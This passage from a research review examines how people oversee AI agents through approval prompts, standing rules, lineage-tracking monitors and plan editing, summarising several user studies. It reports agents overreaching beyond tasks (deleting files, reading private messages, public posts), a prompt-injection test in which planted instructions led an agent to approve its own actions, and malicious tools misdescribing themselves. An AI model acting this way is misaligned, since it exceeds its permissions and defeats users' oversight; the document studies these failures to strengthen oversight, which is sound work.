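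### Most rules postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. The other 26 rules either allowed a category in advance (10) or forbade it (16). Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

Of the 245 overreach actions, 199 prompted participants for a decision under "ask" rules, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and 31 were blocked by "never" rules. Participants approved 133 of the 199 and denied 66. Approvals given when the action came up therefore accounted for 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. All but two of the 35 participants approved at least one overreach action.

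People chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. Forbidding all sending would have blocked the reply to the dinner host as well as the public post. A rule about "sending" doesn't account for the factors that software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described using to decide permissions: the action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where the agent is running.

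But breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". They could not know in advance which actions would come up, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Before the task, every participant answered two example questions in each category, with the same three options. In 22 cases, a participant in the rules group answered "never" to both examples or "allow" to both. They chose the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and "ask" in 10, so people with a clear view of two examples often would not commit to the same answer for the whole category.

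People may be more willing to set a standing rule when the question is narrower. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which pieces of personal data it could share with which tools. Participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%, leaving a little over half for the assistant to ask about again. In Yan's study, 18.6% of rules removed the need to ask again.

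Nearly all of this difference comes from how often people chose to allow. "Never" made up 11.4% of Yan's rules, about the same as in the data-sharing study, but "allow" made up only 7.1%. The two studies aren't closely comparable, because Wu and colleagues asked only about sharing data, and people who believe they are training an assistant may feel obliged to give it reusable answers. Wu's results also vary a lot by subject, with "always share" making up 55.6% of answers about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance.

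### Whether overreach meant harm

Yan's label records whether the task called for an action. The table shows how often participants approved each action when prompted, and these rates suggest that they welcomed some actions that went beyond the task.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
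| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Most people would welcome a call to confirm their flight, so it is harsh to count every approval of that call as a failure of oversight. People in every group were least likely to approve the public post, which would tell strangers that somebody's home may be empty. This suggests that participants read the prompts and weighed the consequences at least roughly.

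Leaving out the airport call lowers the overall approval rates to 32.4%, 39.8% and 60.7%. The people with rules were still by far the most lenient, so the main result doesn't depend on that one questionable action. However, the 59.6% catch rate on these actions can't be compared with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, because some of the approvals counted as misses here were probably sensible.

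However, not all of these approvals were fresh decisions that people would stand by. In 56 cases, a person had answered "never" to the matching example before the task, and their own "ask" rule later prompted them about the action. They approved it in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details.

The wording also changed in a way that could matter. The example about bank records described the assistant looking through "your financial accounts, which you didn't ask it to open". The prompt during the day described the action as "Read your recent bank transactions", so participants had to remember that they hadn't asked for it.

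Wu and colleagues found evidence that this kind of belief affects the answer. When their assistant requested data that a task did not need, people who thought the data necessary shared it about 78% of the time, compared with about 38% for people who recognised it as unnecessary. An assistant that offers to read bank records "to help you budget" sounds as if it needs them.

### Fewer prompts and more approvals

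In Yan's study, the group that saw the most prompts was the strictest, contrary to the common hope that people will judge each prompt more carefully if standing rules reduce the number they see. Participants with rules saw 5.7 overreach prompts each, compared with 7 in the other groups, and approved more of them. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the results, because the group with the most prompts did best and 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The experiment does not show whether rules would help someone who faces hundreds of prompts a week.

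Selection explains a small part of the gap. A person who set a category to "never" received no prompts about it, so the rules group's approval rate left out the strictest decisions. Counting all 245 of the group's overreach actions, whether or not a prompt appeared, removes this effect. Of these, 60.4% went ahead, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups. The gap is then about 6 points smaller.

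The prompts may also have meant different things to each group. Participants with the automated reviewer knew that it prompted them when its confidence was low, so a prompt was a mild warning. Under an "ask" rule, a prompt means only that the action falls in a category the rule covers. This could explain the difference between those two groups, but it doesn't explain why participants who were asked about every action, and so had no warning either, were the strictest of all.

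Time per prompt doesn't explain why the per-action approval group blocked the most. That group was the fastest, averaging about 8 seconds per prompt, compared with 9 for the group with rules and 12 for the group with the automated reviewer. But its average includes easy prompts, such as a search of the inbox, that the other groups never saw.

Another possibility is that people who have set rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. Research on privacy has found something similar. *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, tested whether people are more willing to disclose private information when they feel more in control of it. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2012), where all three worked, users with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information, with larger and possibly riskier audiences.

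Yan's questionnaire doesn't directly support the explanation that rules made people careless by making them feel safer. After the task, participants rated how far they felt in control, how well they understood each decision, how unsure they were, how hard the work felt and whether they would use the interface. All three groups reported high control, and no rating differed reliably between the rules group and either of the others. If the explanation were right, the ratings would probably differ, though a single question to about 35 people per group could miss a modest effect. Yan doesn't claim to know the cause and proposes experiments that vary the wording and timing of prompts and ask people for their reasons.

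A company that surveyed these participants would have concluded from their ratings that all three designs gave people control, even though one design let through about 50% more overreach than the strictest. Michael and Roesner make a similar complaint about commercial agents, whose frequent prompts give an appearance of control that the products don't always provide.

### Rules that settle more

Yan recommends that interfaces show users, as they choose a rule, how much "ask" would leave them to decide later, for instance by listing a few actions that would trigger prompts and estimating how often the prompts would appear. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel, then a chance to undo. One-time exceptions would let users forbid a category of actions and still allow an unusual case.

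Yan also suggests that the software learn from the user's answers. After several approvals of messages to the same person, it could propose an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. This would produce narrower rules, which people seem more willing to write. But in Yan's data, participants with rules approved two-thirds of the overreach prompts they saw, and software that learned from those approvals would propose rules that permanently allow overreach. The software would at least need to show the approvals behind each proposed rule and wait for the user to confirm it, which adds another prompt.

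Refusals are also hard to learn from. A user who denies the $25 lounge pass may object to the price or to any purchase they did not request, and a "Deny" button doesn't record which. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that users be able to reject one action without ruling out the whole approach, and the reverse.

People also commit more easily when they can take the commitment back. Michael and Roesner found that once a user gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it inside the app for that session. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. Of the 21 research proposals they reviewed, only 6 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. When permissions are this hard to revoke, choosing "ask" is sensible even for people who would otherwise commit.

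### Sorting tools into categories

A rule such as "never delete anything" depends on software that can identify which tools delete things. For the prototype, Yan had a language model assign each tool to consequence categories based on its name, description and list of inputs. The experiment with people did not use this classifier. Yan tested it separately on 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand, including 20 used earlier to refine the model's instructions.

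On the 100 unseen tools, the model's full set of labels matched the human set 69.0% of the time. Across all 120 tools, it got the main action right in 90.0% of cases, so many of its errors were about secondary effects. A keyword search of the tool's name and description, a much cheaper method, got the main action right in 78.3% of cases and the full set of labels in 43.3%.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. These are percentages of tools, so if the classifier overlooks that a tool deletes files, the user's rule against deletion can fail each time the agent picks that tool, without any sign to the user.

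Asking the user whenever the classifier's confidence was low cut the share of forbidden tools that could run without review only from 14% to 11%, and it raised the share of unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The classifier's confidence was often high when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, although 5 of 10 deliberately difficult tools received different action labels across repeated runs. Yan also tested only honest descriptions, but a malicious tool could describe itself as harmless.

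A tool that runs shell commands has no single right label, because its effect depends on the command and the classifier is given only the tool's description. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself and should support firm technical limits on the agent. In this test, the software failed to recognize deletion for about one tool in seven, though someone who has forbidden deletion can reasonably assume that it will. It would help if the screen listed the tools each rule covers, so that the person writing the rules could notice a missing one and add it.

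## What an approval prompt must show: the consequence ledger experiment

Every prompt in Yan's experiment described the action accurately and in plain language, whereas many real prompts show only a bare command. Even an accurate description can mislead when the harm depends on something the agent did earlier. For example, in the invoice task, the agent is about to send the auditor a file of raw invoice rows, although the user allowed only summary totals.

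Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and tested it against three simpler screens. People using the ledger approved 24.2% of forbidden requests, compared with 55.0% for people using an ordinary prompt. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information around the consequence may also have helped, but this is less certain.

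### Commands that hide their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the source of the "python3 setup.py" example, examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. GitHub supplied 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

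In one of the 31 reports involving an uninformative prompt, Codex displayed only the first of several chained commands, so the user couldn't see the others before approving. A complete prompt can also be hard to read. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in one file, the prompt displayed a short program that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about "sed -i", which edits files in place. Choosing it would have allowed any edit made with that command.

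Clearer prompts wouldn't have helped everyone. One user approved a series of commands that deleted configuration files without reading any of the prompts.

The collection can't show how often uninformative prompts lead to damage, because it contains only publicly reported problems and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses without demonstrated harm. It does show that the text of a command is a poor guide to its effect. In 52 reports, even the software's own filters failed because they checked a command's wording instead of its effect on files.

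### Prompts that show the effect

The same researchers built YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the user's files. It lets commands run but keeps their changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. A user can't undo the disclosure of a secret, so YoloFS asks before a command reads something sensitive, such as a private key. The prompt names the file and the operation, whichever command is responsible. Across 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 responses from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it. A script answered the prompts, so this result measures how often users are interrupted, not how well they judge the prompts.

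At the end of a session, the user reviews a list of the files that the agent changed, deleted or renamed. The agent sees a similar list after each command. The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8. In one of the other 3, a deployment script deleted the project's source folder, and the agent treated the deletion as normal. Only a user could have caught it then, in the final review, but no users took part in the test.

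The same command can also have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu et al.) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files. Each project defines its own clean-up step, so the command deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code and version history in another.

They also measured how the evidence given to a reviewer affects its decisions, using a language model as the reviewer. Each dangerous task was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command.

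| Evidence given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing predicted effects made the reviewer safer, but the reviewer still blocked most of the harmless tasks. Showing observed effects nearly eliminated these false refusals. People may respond differently to the same evidence.

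Showing the effect still wouldn't solve the invoice task, because the user expects the agent to send report.csv to the auditor.

### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if a reviewer can recognise it from the pending action alone, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. They call it cumulative if the reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the action with earlier events. The invoice email is a cumulative violation because the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

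This distinction affects the screen's design because highlighting the recipient is enough to help a reviewer catch an email addressed to the wrong person, but not one that sends the wrong data to the right person.

The ledger's design assumes that an attacker can control what the agent reads, such as a vendor's note, but can't change the user's restriction, the recorder that logs the agent's actions or the software that enforces decisions. An attack succeeds only if the forbidden action runs, so a bad request that somebody refuses doesn't count.

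### Tracking where a file came from

Some agent systems already control the flow of data by labelling it. In the systems that Michael and Roesner describe, public data can go to private tools, but private data can't go to public ones. Users can often label their own requests but not outside data or tools. The invoice task also needs finer distinctions than "public" and "private", because the auditor may receive the totals but not the rows behind them.

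Hossain and colleagues instead keep a lineage graph that links each file to the data it came from. When the agent reads inputs z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the software applies this rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the ancestry of z, ∪ combines the ancestries of all the inputs, and ⊇ means the new file's ancestry includes at least everything on the right. A new file therefore inherits the full ancestry of every input, and changing a file's name doesn't erase its history. If the agent copies report.csv to final.csv, the raw invoice rows stay in the ancestry of final.csv.

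The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps an input in the ancestry even if none of its content reached the new file. Under this rule, a correct report of totals descends from the raw rows, because the agent had to read them to add them up. Ancestry alone can't separate the report the user wanted from the one the user prohibited, so the monitor, the software that checks pending actions, also has to consider how the agent made the file, such as whether it added the rows up or copied them.

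Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and its history, compares it with the user's restriction, and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown:** the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- **Violation:** the record is complete and the effect would break the restriction.
- **Allowed:** the record is complete and the effect would not break the restriction.

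If the agent created report.csv with a tool that the recorder couldn't observe, the verdict should be "unknown". A system with only two verdicts would have to treat the missing evidence either as safe or as proof of a violation.

### What the ledger shows the reviewer

Hossain and colleagues base the screen on four principles. The first is to restate the user's intent, so the screen opens by quoting the original restriction word for word. Yan's participants had no such reminder when the assistant offered to read their bank transactions.

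The ledger also links the review to the exact action by showing the tool, file and recipient that the separate recorder captured. If any of these changes after the review, the software should check the action again.

A short statement directly above the decision buttons combines the pending action with the relevant history. In the invoice task, the reviewer reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the approved auditor. The screen doesn't show the monitor's verdict or label the email a violation, so the reviewer still has to check this consequence against the restriction.

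The last principle is that reviewers should be able to check every claim. The statement links to the events that support it, which the reviewer can open, and the screen marks any gaps in the evidence. This is meant to guard against automation bias.

### The experiment

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice requests, each person decided whether to approve 12 more, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were forbidden. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and the agent's work took up to 12 steps.

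The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The exact-action prompt added the details of the tool call. The chronological log added the user's original restriction and every earlier event. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence.

| | Conventional prompt | Exact-action prompt | Chronological log | Ledger |
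|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests approved | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
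| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

### More information or better organisation

People using the log approved 27 fewer forbidden requests than people using the conventional prompt, and people using the ledger approved 10 fewer still. Adding information therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the total improvement, and reorganising it accounted for the rest.

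The experiment can't show which information mattered most. The log introduced the user's restriction and the history together, so either could account for its advantage over the exact-action prompt. Testing a prompt that adds only the restriction would be useful, because a product can quote the restriction much more easily than it can record every step and track every file.

The ledger and the log contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. After adjusting for differences between people, scenarios and task order, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's. Given their model and data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 19.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher (the 95% credible interval). This range includes zero, so the ledger may be no better than the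 log at preventing unsafe approvals, and 20 people per screen are too few to determine whether it is.

Comprehension was about 5 points higher with the ledger, but the interval again includes zero (4.1 points lower to 14.8 higher). The evidence on speed is slightly stronger, with decisions taking about 5.4 seconds less than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). People found the two screens about equally demanding. The ledger probably saves them some of the effort of connecting events, but they still have to read the evidence.

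Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analyses, which they describe as exploratory. They also don't say whether they assigned people to the screens at random. If more careful volunteers happened to get the ledger, that could explain some of its advantage.

Each decision took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and people refused more legitimate requests. If the experiment's rates held in a queue where 5 of every 1,000 requests are forbidden, people using the ledger instead of the conventional prompt would catch about 1.5 more forbidden requests per 1,000 and refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile for large payments but not for calendar invitations. The actual rates would probably differ when forbidden requests are so rare.

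### Dependencies across several files

The ledger's advantage over the log was similar for local and cumulative violations. People using the ledger approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 of 80 for people using the log. For local violations, they approved 7 of 40 with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log. If the ledger helps mainly by connecting earlier events, its advantage should be larger for cumulative violations. The groups are too small to rule out such a difference, but some of the benefit may come from having a clear statement next to the buttons.

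When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30 requests. For example, an agent might copy invoice rows into a working file, merge that file with another and export the result as a report. The ledger's single statement could connect the report to the invoices without making the intermediate steps clear. Hossain and colleagues think the statement may be too compressed for such cases and suggest a small diagram of the file's history or a step-by-step explanation.

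Their explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't show that these cases are especially hard for people using the ledger. Seven of 30 is 23.3%, close to the ledger's overall rate of 24.2%. People using the log did better on these requests than on forbidden requests in general. The ledger failed only in that it brought no improvement, and one or two different decisions would have changed the comparison.

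### Consequences the monitor misses

Participants always saw correct statements. In a real product, the monitor has to find the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it without human reviewers on 120 forbidden actions and 120 legitimate ones. It identified 107 of the forbidden actions (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Among the legitimate actions, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" for 2. The forbidden actions were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they provide less evidence than 120 unrelated cases would.

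The monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It detected 48 of the cumulative violations without the lineage links, and 16 without any memory of earlier events. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it detected 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the restriction the user set.

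If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer may have no reason to suspect one. In the invoice task, if the monitor failed to connect report.csv with the raw rows, the statement above the buttons would omit those rows, and the email would again look like an ordinary message to the auditor. The reviewer could still search the history for the connection, but the ledger is supposed to make that search unnecessary.

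A modest error rate in the monitor could cancel out the benefit of organising the evidence. Suppose reviewers caught 75.8% of the violations that the monitor identified, as they did in the experiment when the statements were correct, and none of the others. They would catch roughly 68% of all violations, almost the same as the 67.5% that reviewers caught with the log in the experiment. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some reviewers would notice violations that the monitor missed, especially if the screen showed a gap in the evidence.

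A wrong statement could also make people more confident in a bad decision. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. They cite an earlier study in which a display helped people find errors in traces faster but also increased their false confidence.

Missing records make the monitor much less useful. When the recorder captured only part of the agent's activity, the monitor detected 63.8% of cumulative violations. If every "unknown" action was then blocked, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

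### Blocking violations without a person

The monitor can also act as a gate that blocks an action without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each in 120 runs that contained an attack. When the software approved every request, the Llama agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 runs (43.3%). When the gate blocked every action with a "violation" or "unknown" verdict, the number fell to 6 (5.0%). For the Qwen agent, it fell from 58 to 7. The gate also stopped some legitimate work. Completed tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen.

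These results compare the gate with approving everything, so they don't show that it would outperform a careful person. But if the software can establish that an action breaks the user's restriction, there is little reason to let a tired reviewer approve it. Hossain and colleagues suggest using the gate for clear cases and sending "unknown" cases to a person, along with what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then need a way to get that evidence, such as opening the file, or they would be guessing.

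### Tying approval to the exact action

Suppose the reviewer opens report.csv, sees only totals and approves the email. If the agent rewrites the file before sending it, the approval applies to something the reviewer never saw. A useful approval has to cover the exact tool, recipient and content, and lapse if any of them changes.

European payment rules provide a precedent for tying approval to an exact action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the payer must see the amount and the payee when authorising a remote payment, and that changing either invalidates the authentication code. Software for building agents often lacks this protection. Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could measure, three tied approval to the exact action, one did so partly and four did not.

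Hossain and colleagues' gate ties approval to the details of the call that the reviewer saw. If those details identify the file only as "report.csv", the approval would still apply after the file was rewritten under the same name. To prevent this, the software could keep the approved copy and send that one, or store a digital fingerprint of the file and check it before sending.

For shell commands, Wu and colleagues' sealed container avoids the problem. If the reviewer approves, the software keeps the state the trial run produced and doesn't run the command again. A second run could behave differently, for instance if the program depends on the time of day.

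Tying an approval to a proposal doesn't make the proposal accurate. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to its proposal but doesn't check whether a model's declaration matches its source. In tests with loan requests, the system refused loans that the model declared to be above its authorised limit but paid several for which the declaration understated the request.

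## Approving and editing the plan: Magentic-UI and related studies

A person who approves a plan agrees to a series of actions whose details are mostly undecided. This leaves the agent much more room than approval of one exact email, which the agent can't then change. In return, the person can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has spent an hour on it.

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, lets the user and the agent write the plan together. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report that people who tried the prototype often edited plans, but the study didn't measure whether they noticed bad ones. In an experiment by other researchers using an older model, people could repair flawed plans but still trusted some they shouldn't have.

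### From a request to an accepted plan

In Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. When a user gives it a task, such as buying a charger for a Surface laptop, the Orchestrator asks a question if it finds the request unclear. Otherwise it drafts a plan, sometimes after a web search. Each step of the plan has a title, a plain-language description and the name of the agent that will do it.

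The first step might be to find the charger on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can rewrite that step. They can also add, delete or reorder steps, or describe the change in the chat and let the Orchestrator revise the plan. The user then reviews the new version, and the agents start work only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".

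Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for plans because a Python program, though more flexible, would be harder to read. The steps run in a fixed order without branches, so a user who wants the agent to ask before it buys a substitute has to write that condition into the text of a step and rely on the agent to follow it.

### Control during the run

While the agents work, the screen shows a progress bar, a log of actions under each step and the live browser. The user can pause the run or click on the browser to take it over. The agents can also hand work back to the user, such as when a website shows a CAPTCHA. The Orchestrator has instructions to try the other agents first and to ask the user only for clarification or when it is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by using the system informally, because they had no data on when to interrupt the user.

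Some actions need separate approval even after the user accepts the plan. Before each action, a component called the action guard checks the label that the developer gave that type of action. If the label is "always irreversible", as for uploading a file, the user gets an approval prompt. If it is "never irreversible", as for scrolling, the action runs. Clicking a button could be either, so a language model decides whether to ask the user, and it is instructed to ask when unsure. The instruction gives examples of actions that need approval, including submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase. Users can also list the websites that the agent may visit without approval. In the charger task, the user would accept the plan first and get a separate prompt for the purchase.

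If the Orchestrator decides that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to accept it. Smaller departures don't trigger this, since each agent can take several actions within a step and change its approach after an error without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw an agent do more in a step than its description implied. Plans were also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks they used, so a step such as "find the latest papers" can cover many actions. The user can read about these actions in the log, but is asked to approve one only if it triggers the action guard or leads to an unlisted website.

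### Tests with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether help from a user leads to more correct answers. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that have short factual answers and can require web searches, code and file handling. A language model simulated the user. It commented on plans, responded when Magentic-UI requested help, and gave a final answer itself if Magentic-UI produced none. One simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agents, and another ran on the same model as the agents but had notes on each task, including a plan written by a person.

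| | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a simulated user on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had notes on the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The simulated user with notes raised the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, but better plans may have contributed little to that gain. This user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and its notes often contained the correct answer. If all the answers it supplied were right, they could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points. It also leaked the answer to the agent in about 6% of tasks, despite instructions meant to prevent this.

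Mozannar and colleagues regard the gains as a lower bound because real users can step in at any time, not just when the system asks. But real users get bored and rarely have a written solution in front of them. GAIA tasks also end in an answer rather than a payment or an email, so these results don't show whether users would stop a harmful action.

A separate test covered 24 attacks and risky requests, such as a web page with planted instructions to leak the user's private keys. None succeeded with the default settings. In more than half of them, the agent wrote a new plan and waited for approval. No people judged those plans, so the test gives little evidence of whether users would have refused them. If a user had approved a bad plan, the sandbox would have limited the damage. When the researchers switched the protections off, planted instructions could lead the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's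 own web interface and approve its own actions.

### Twelve real users

The study with real people was qualitative and had only twelve participants, all with some experience of agents. Each spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They commented aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards.

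Seven participants made or mentioned edits to the plan before the run, usually to add their own preferences. Four found that the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it ignored their changes. Five found the plans wordy or complained that one step contained several ideas. Ten changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. These later changes suggest that people can't think of all their preferences in advance. The counts come from open-ended sessions, so a participant who didn't mention a problem may still have had it.

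Participants wanted approval prompts for payments and emails, but six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan again after requesting a change to it. The system scored 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five participants said they would like to use it often.

The researchers didn't plant errors in the plans, so the study can't be used to measure how often users would catch them. One participant reported being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't clearly understand how the system worked. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it. Zhu and Cai class Magentic-UI among preprints and technical reports, which often lack peer review and independent replication. The tests also date from spring 2025, and newer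 models would probably need less help.

### MagenticLite and Cocoa

The next version, MagenticLite, appears to rely less on a plan approved at the start. It was announced on 21 May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *Microsoft Research releases MagenticLite and small models for local agents*. MagenticLite works with small models and plans step by step during the run, so that it can change course more easily. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* lists the features kept from Magentic-UI, including a view of the agent's actions, user takeover and approval at critical points such as payments and logins. The list doesn't include the plan editor, though Microsoft doesn't say that the editor was removed. Magentic-UI is still available on its own branch, according to Microsoft's project page, *MagenticLite*.

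If an agent works out its steps as it goes, nobody can approve the whole plan beforehand, so oversight depends more on the approval prompts at critical points. Microsoft has also adjusted these prompts so that they no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. It does not report how many risky actions now go ahead without a prompt.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) uses the plan to divide the work between the person and the agent. The system, built for scientific researchers, puts the plan inside a shared document, along with each side's role and progress. A researcher might assign the search for papers to the agent and choose the relevant ones themselves. In Magentic-UI, the agents do most of the work by default and ask the user for help when they need it.

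A user who keeps a step has to do it themselves, which takes more attention than pressing "approve". In the invoice task, a user who kept the email to the auditor would have to attach report.csv and might well open it first. But the user has to know in advance which steps to keep. Mozannar and colleagues, who built the rival system Magentic-UI, point out that Cocoa's agent can't unexpectedly hand work back during the run or revise the plan outside the planning phase.

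### When a plausible plan is wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a controlled experiment on what people gain from reviewing the plan, the actions or both. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo. One group could change neither the plan nor its execution, a second could edit the plan, a third could control the execution, and a fourth could do both.

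Participants with control over planning could change, add, delete or split steps. Those with control over execution saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, give feedback, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves.

The assistant's plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card debt and booking a television repair were flawed, while those for setting alarms, booking flights and organising a trip to Japan were correct. Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated when participants trusted good plans and results and distrusted bad ones.

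Some flaws in the plans were hard to see. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step combined two actions, it could drop one. "Check the debt and pay it" sounds sensible, but the assistant might only check the debt.

User involvement improved task results because people could repair flawed plans and correct wrong actions, but it didn't make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues had predicted that editing a plan would make people think critically, as debugging does. They suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Involvement also took more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and made the plans worse in some tasks.

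The design makes it hard to isolate the effect of a bad plan on trust. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and all three correct plans were for tasks rated less risky. A difference in trust between good and bad plans could therefore reflect the subject of the task, such as money, rather than the quality of the plan. This is less of a problem for comparisons between the groups.

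Participants were also acting on someone else's request. In the flight task, the user mentions a meeting next Wednesday but asks to fly out tomorrow morning and return tomorrow night. Participants could check that the plan matched the instruction but, unlike a real traveller, could not know whether those dates made sense.

GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old. Current models write better plans, so reviewers should see fewer flawed ones, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot, and people may check less carefully when most plans are good. The experiment needs repeating with a current model before designers rely on the size of its effects. A newer figure is that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't measure the share of flawed plans they catch.

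Experienced developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that these developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and become so distant from the code that even simple faults are hard to find and fix. Relying on the plan saves time and works well when the agent keeps to it, but it is risky with agents like those in Magentic-UI, which often do more than a step describes.

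### A wrong goal and a wrong recipient

Suppose the agent proposes this plan for the invoice task:

1. Open this quarter's invoices.
2. Match them against payments.
3. Write a report of the totals.
4. Email the report to the auditor.

If the agent had misunderstood the request, the last step might be "Email suppliers about unpaid invoices". The user could spot this immediately, because they know what they asked for and the mistake is visible in the text of the plan.

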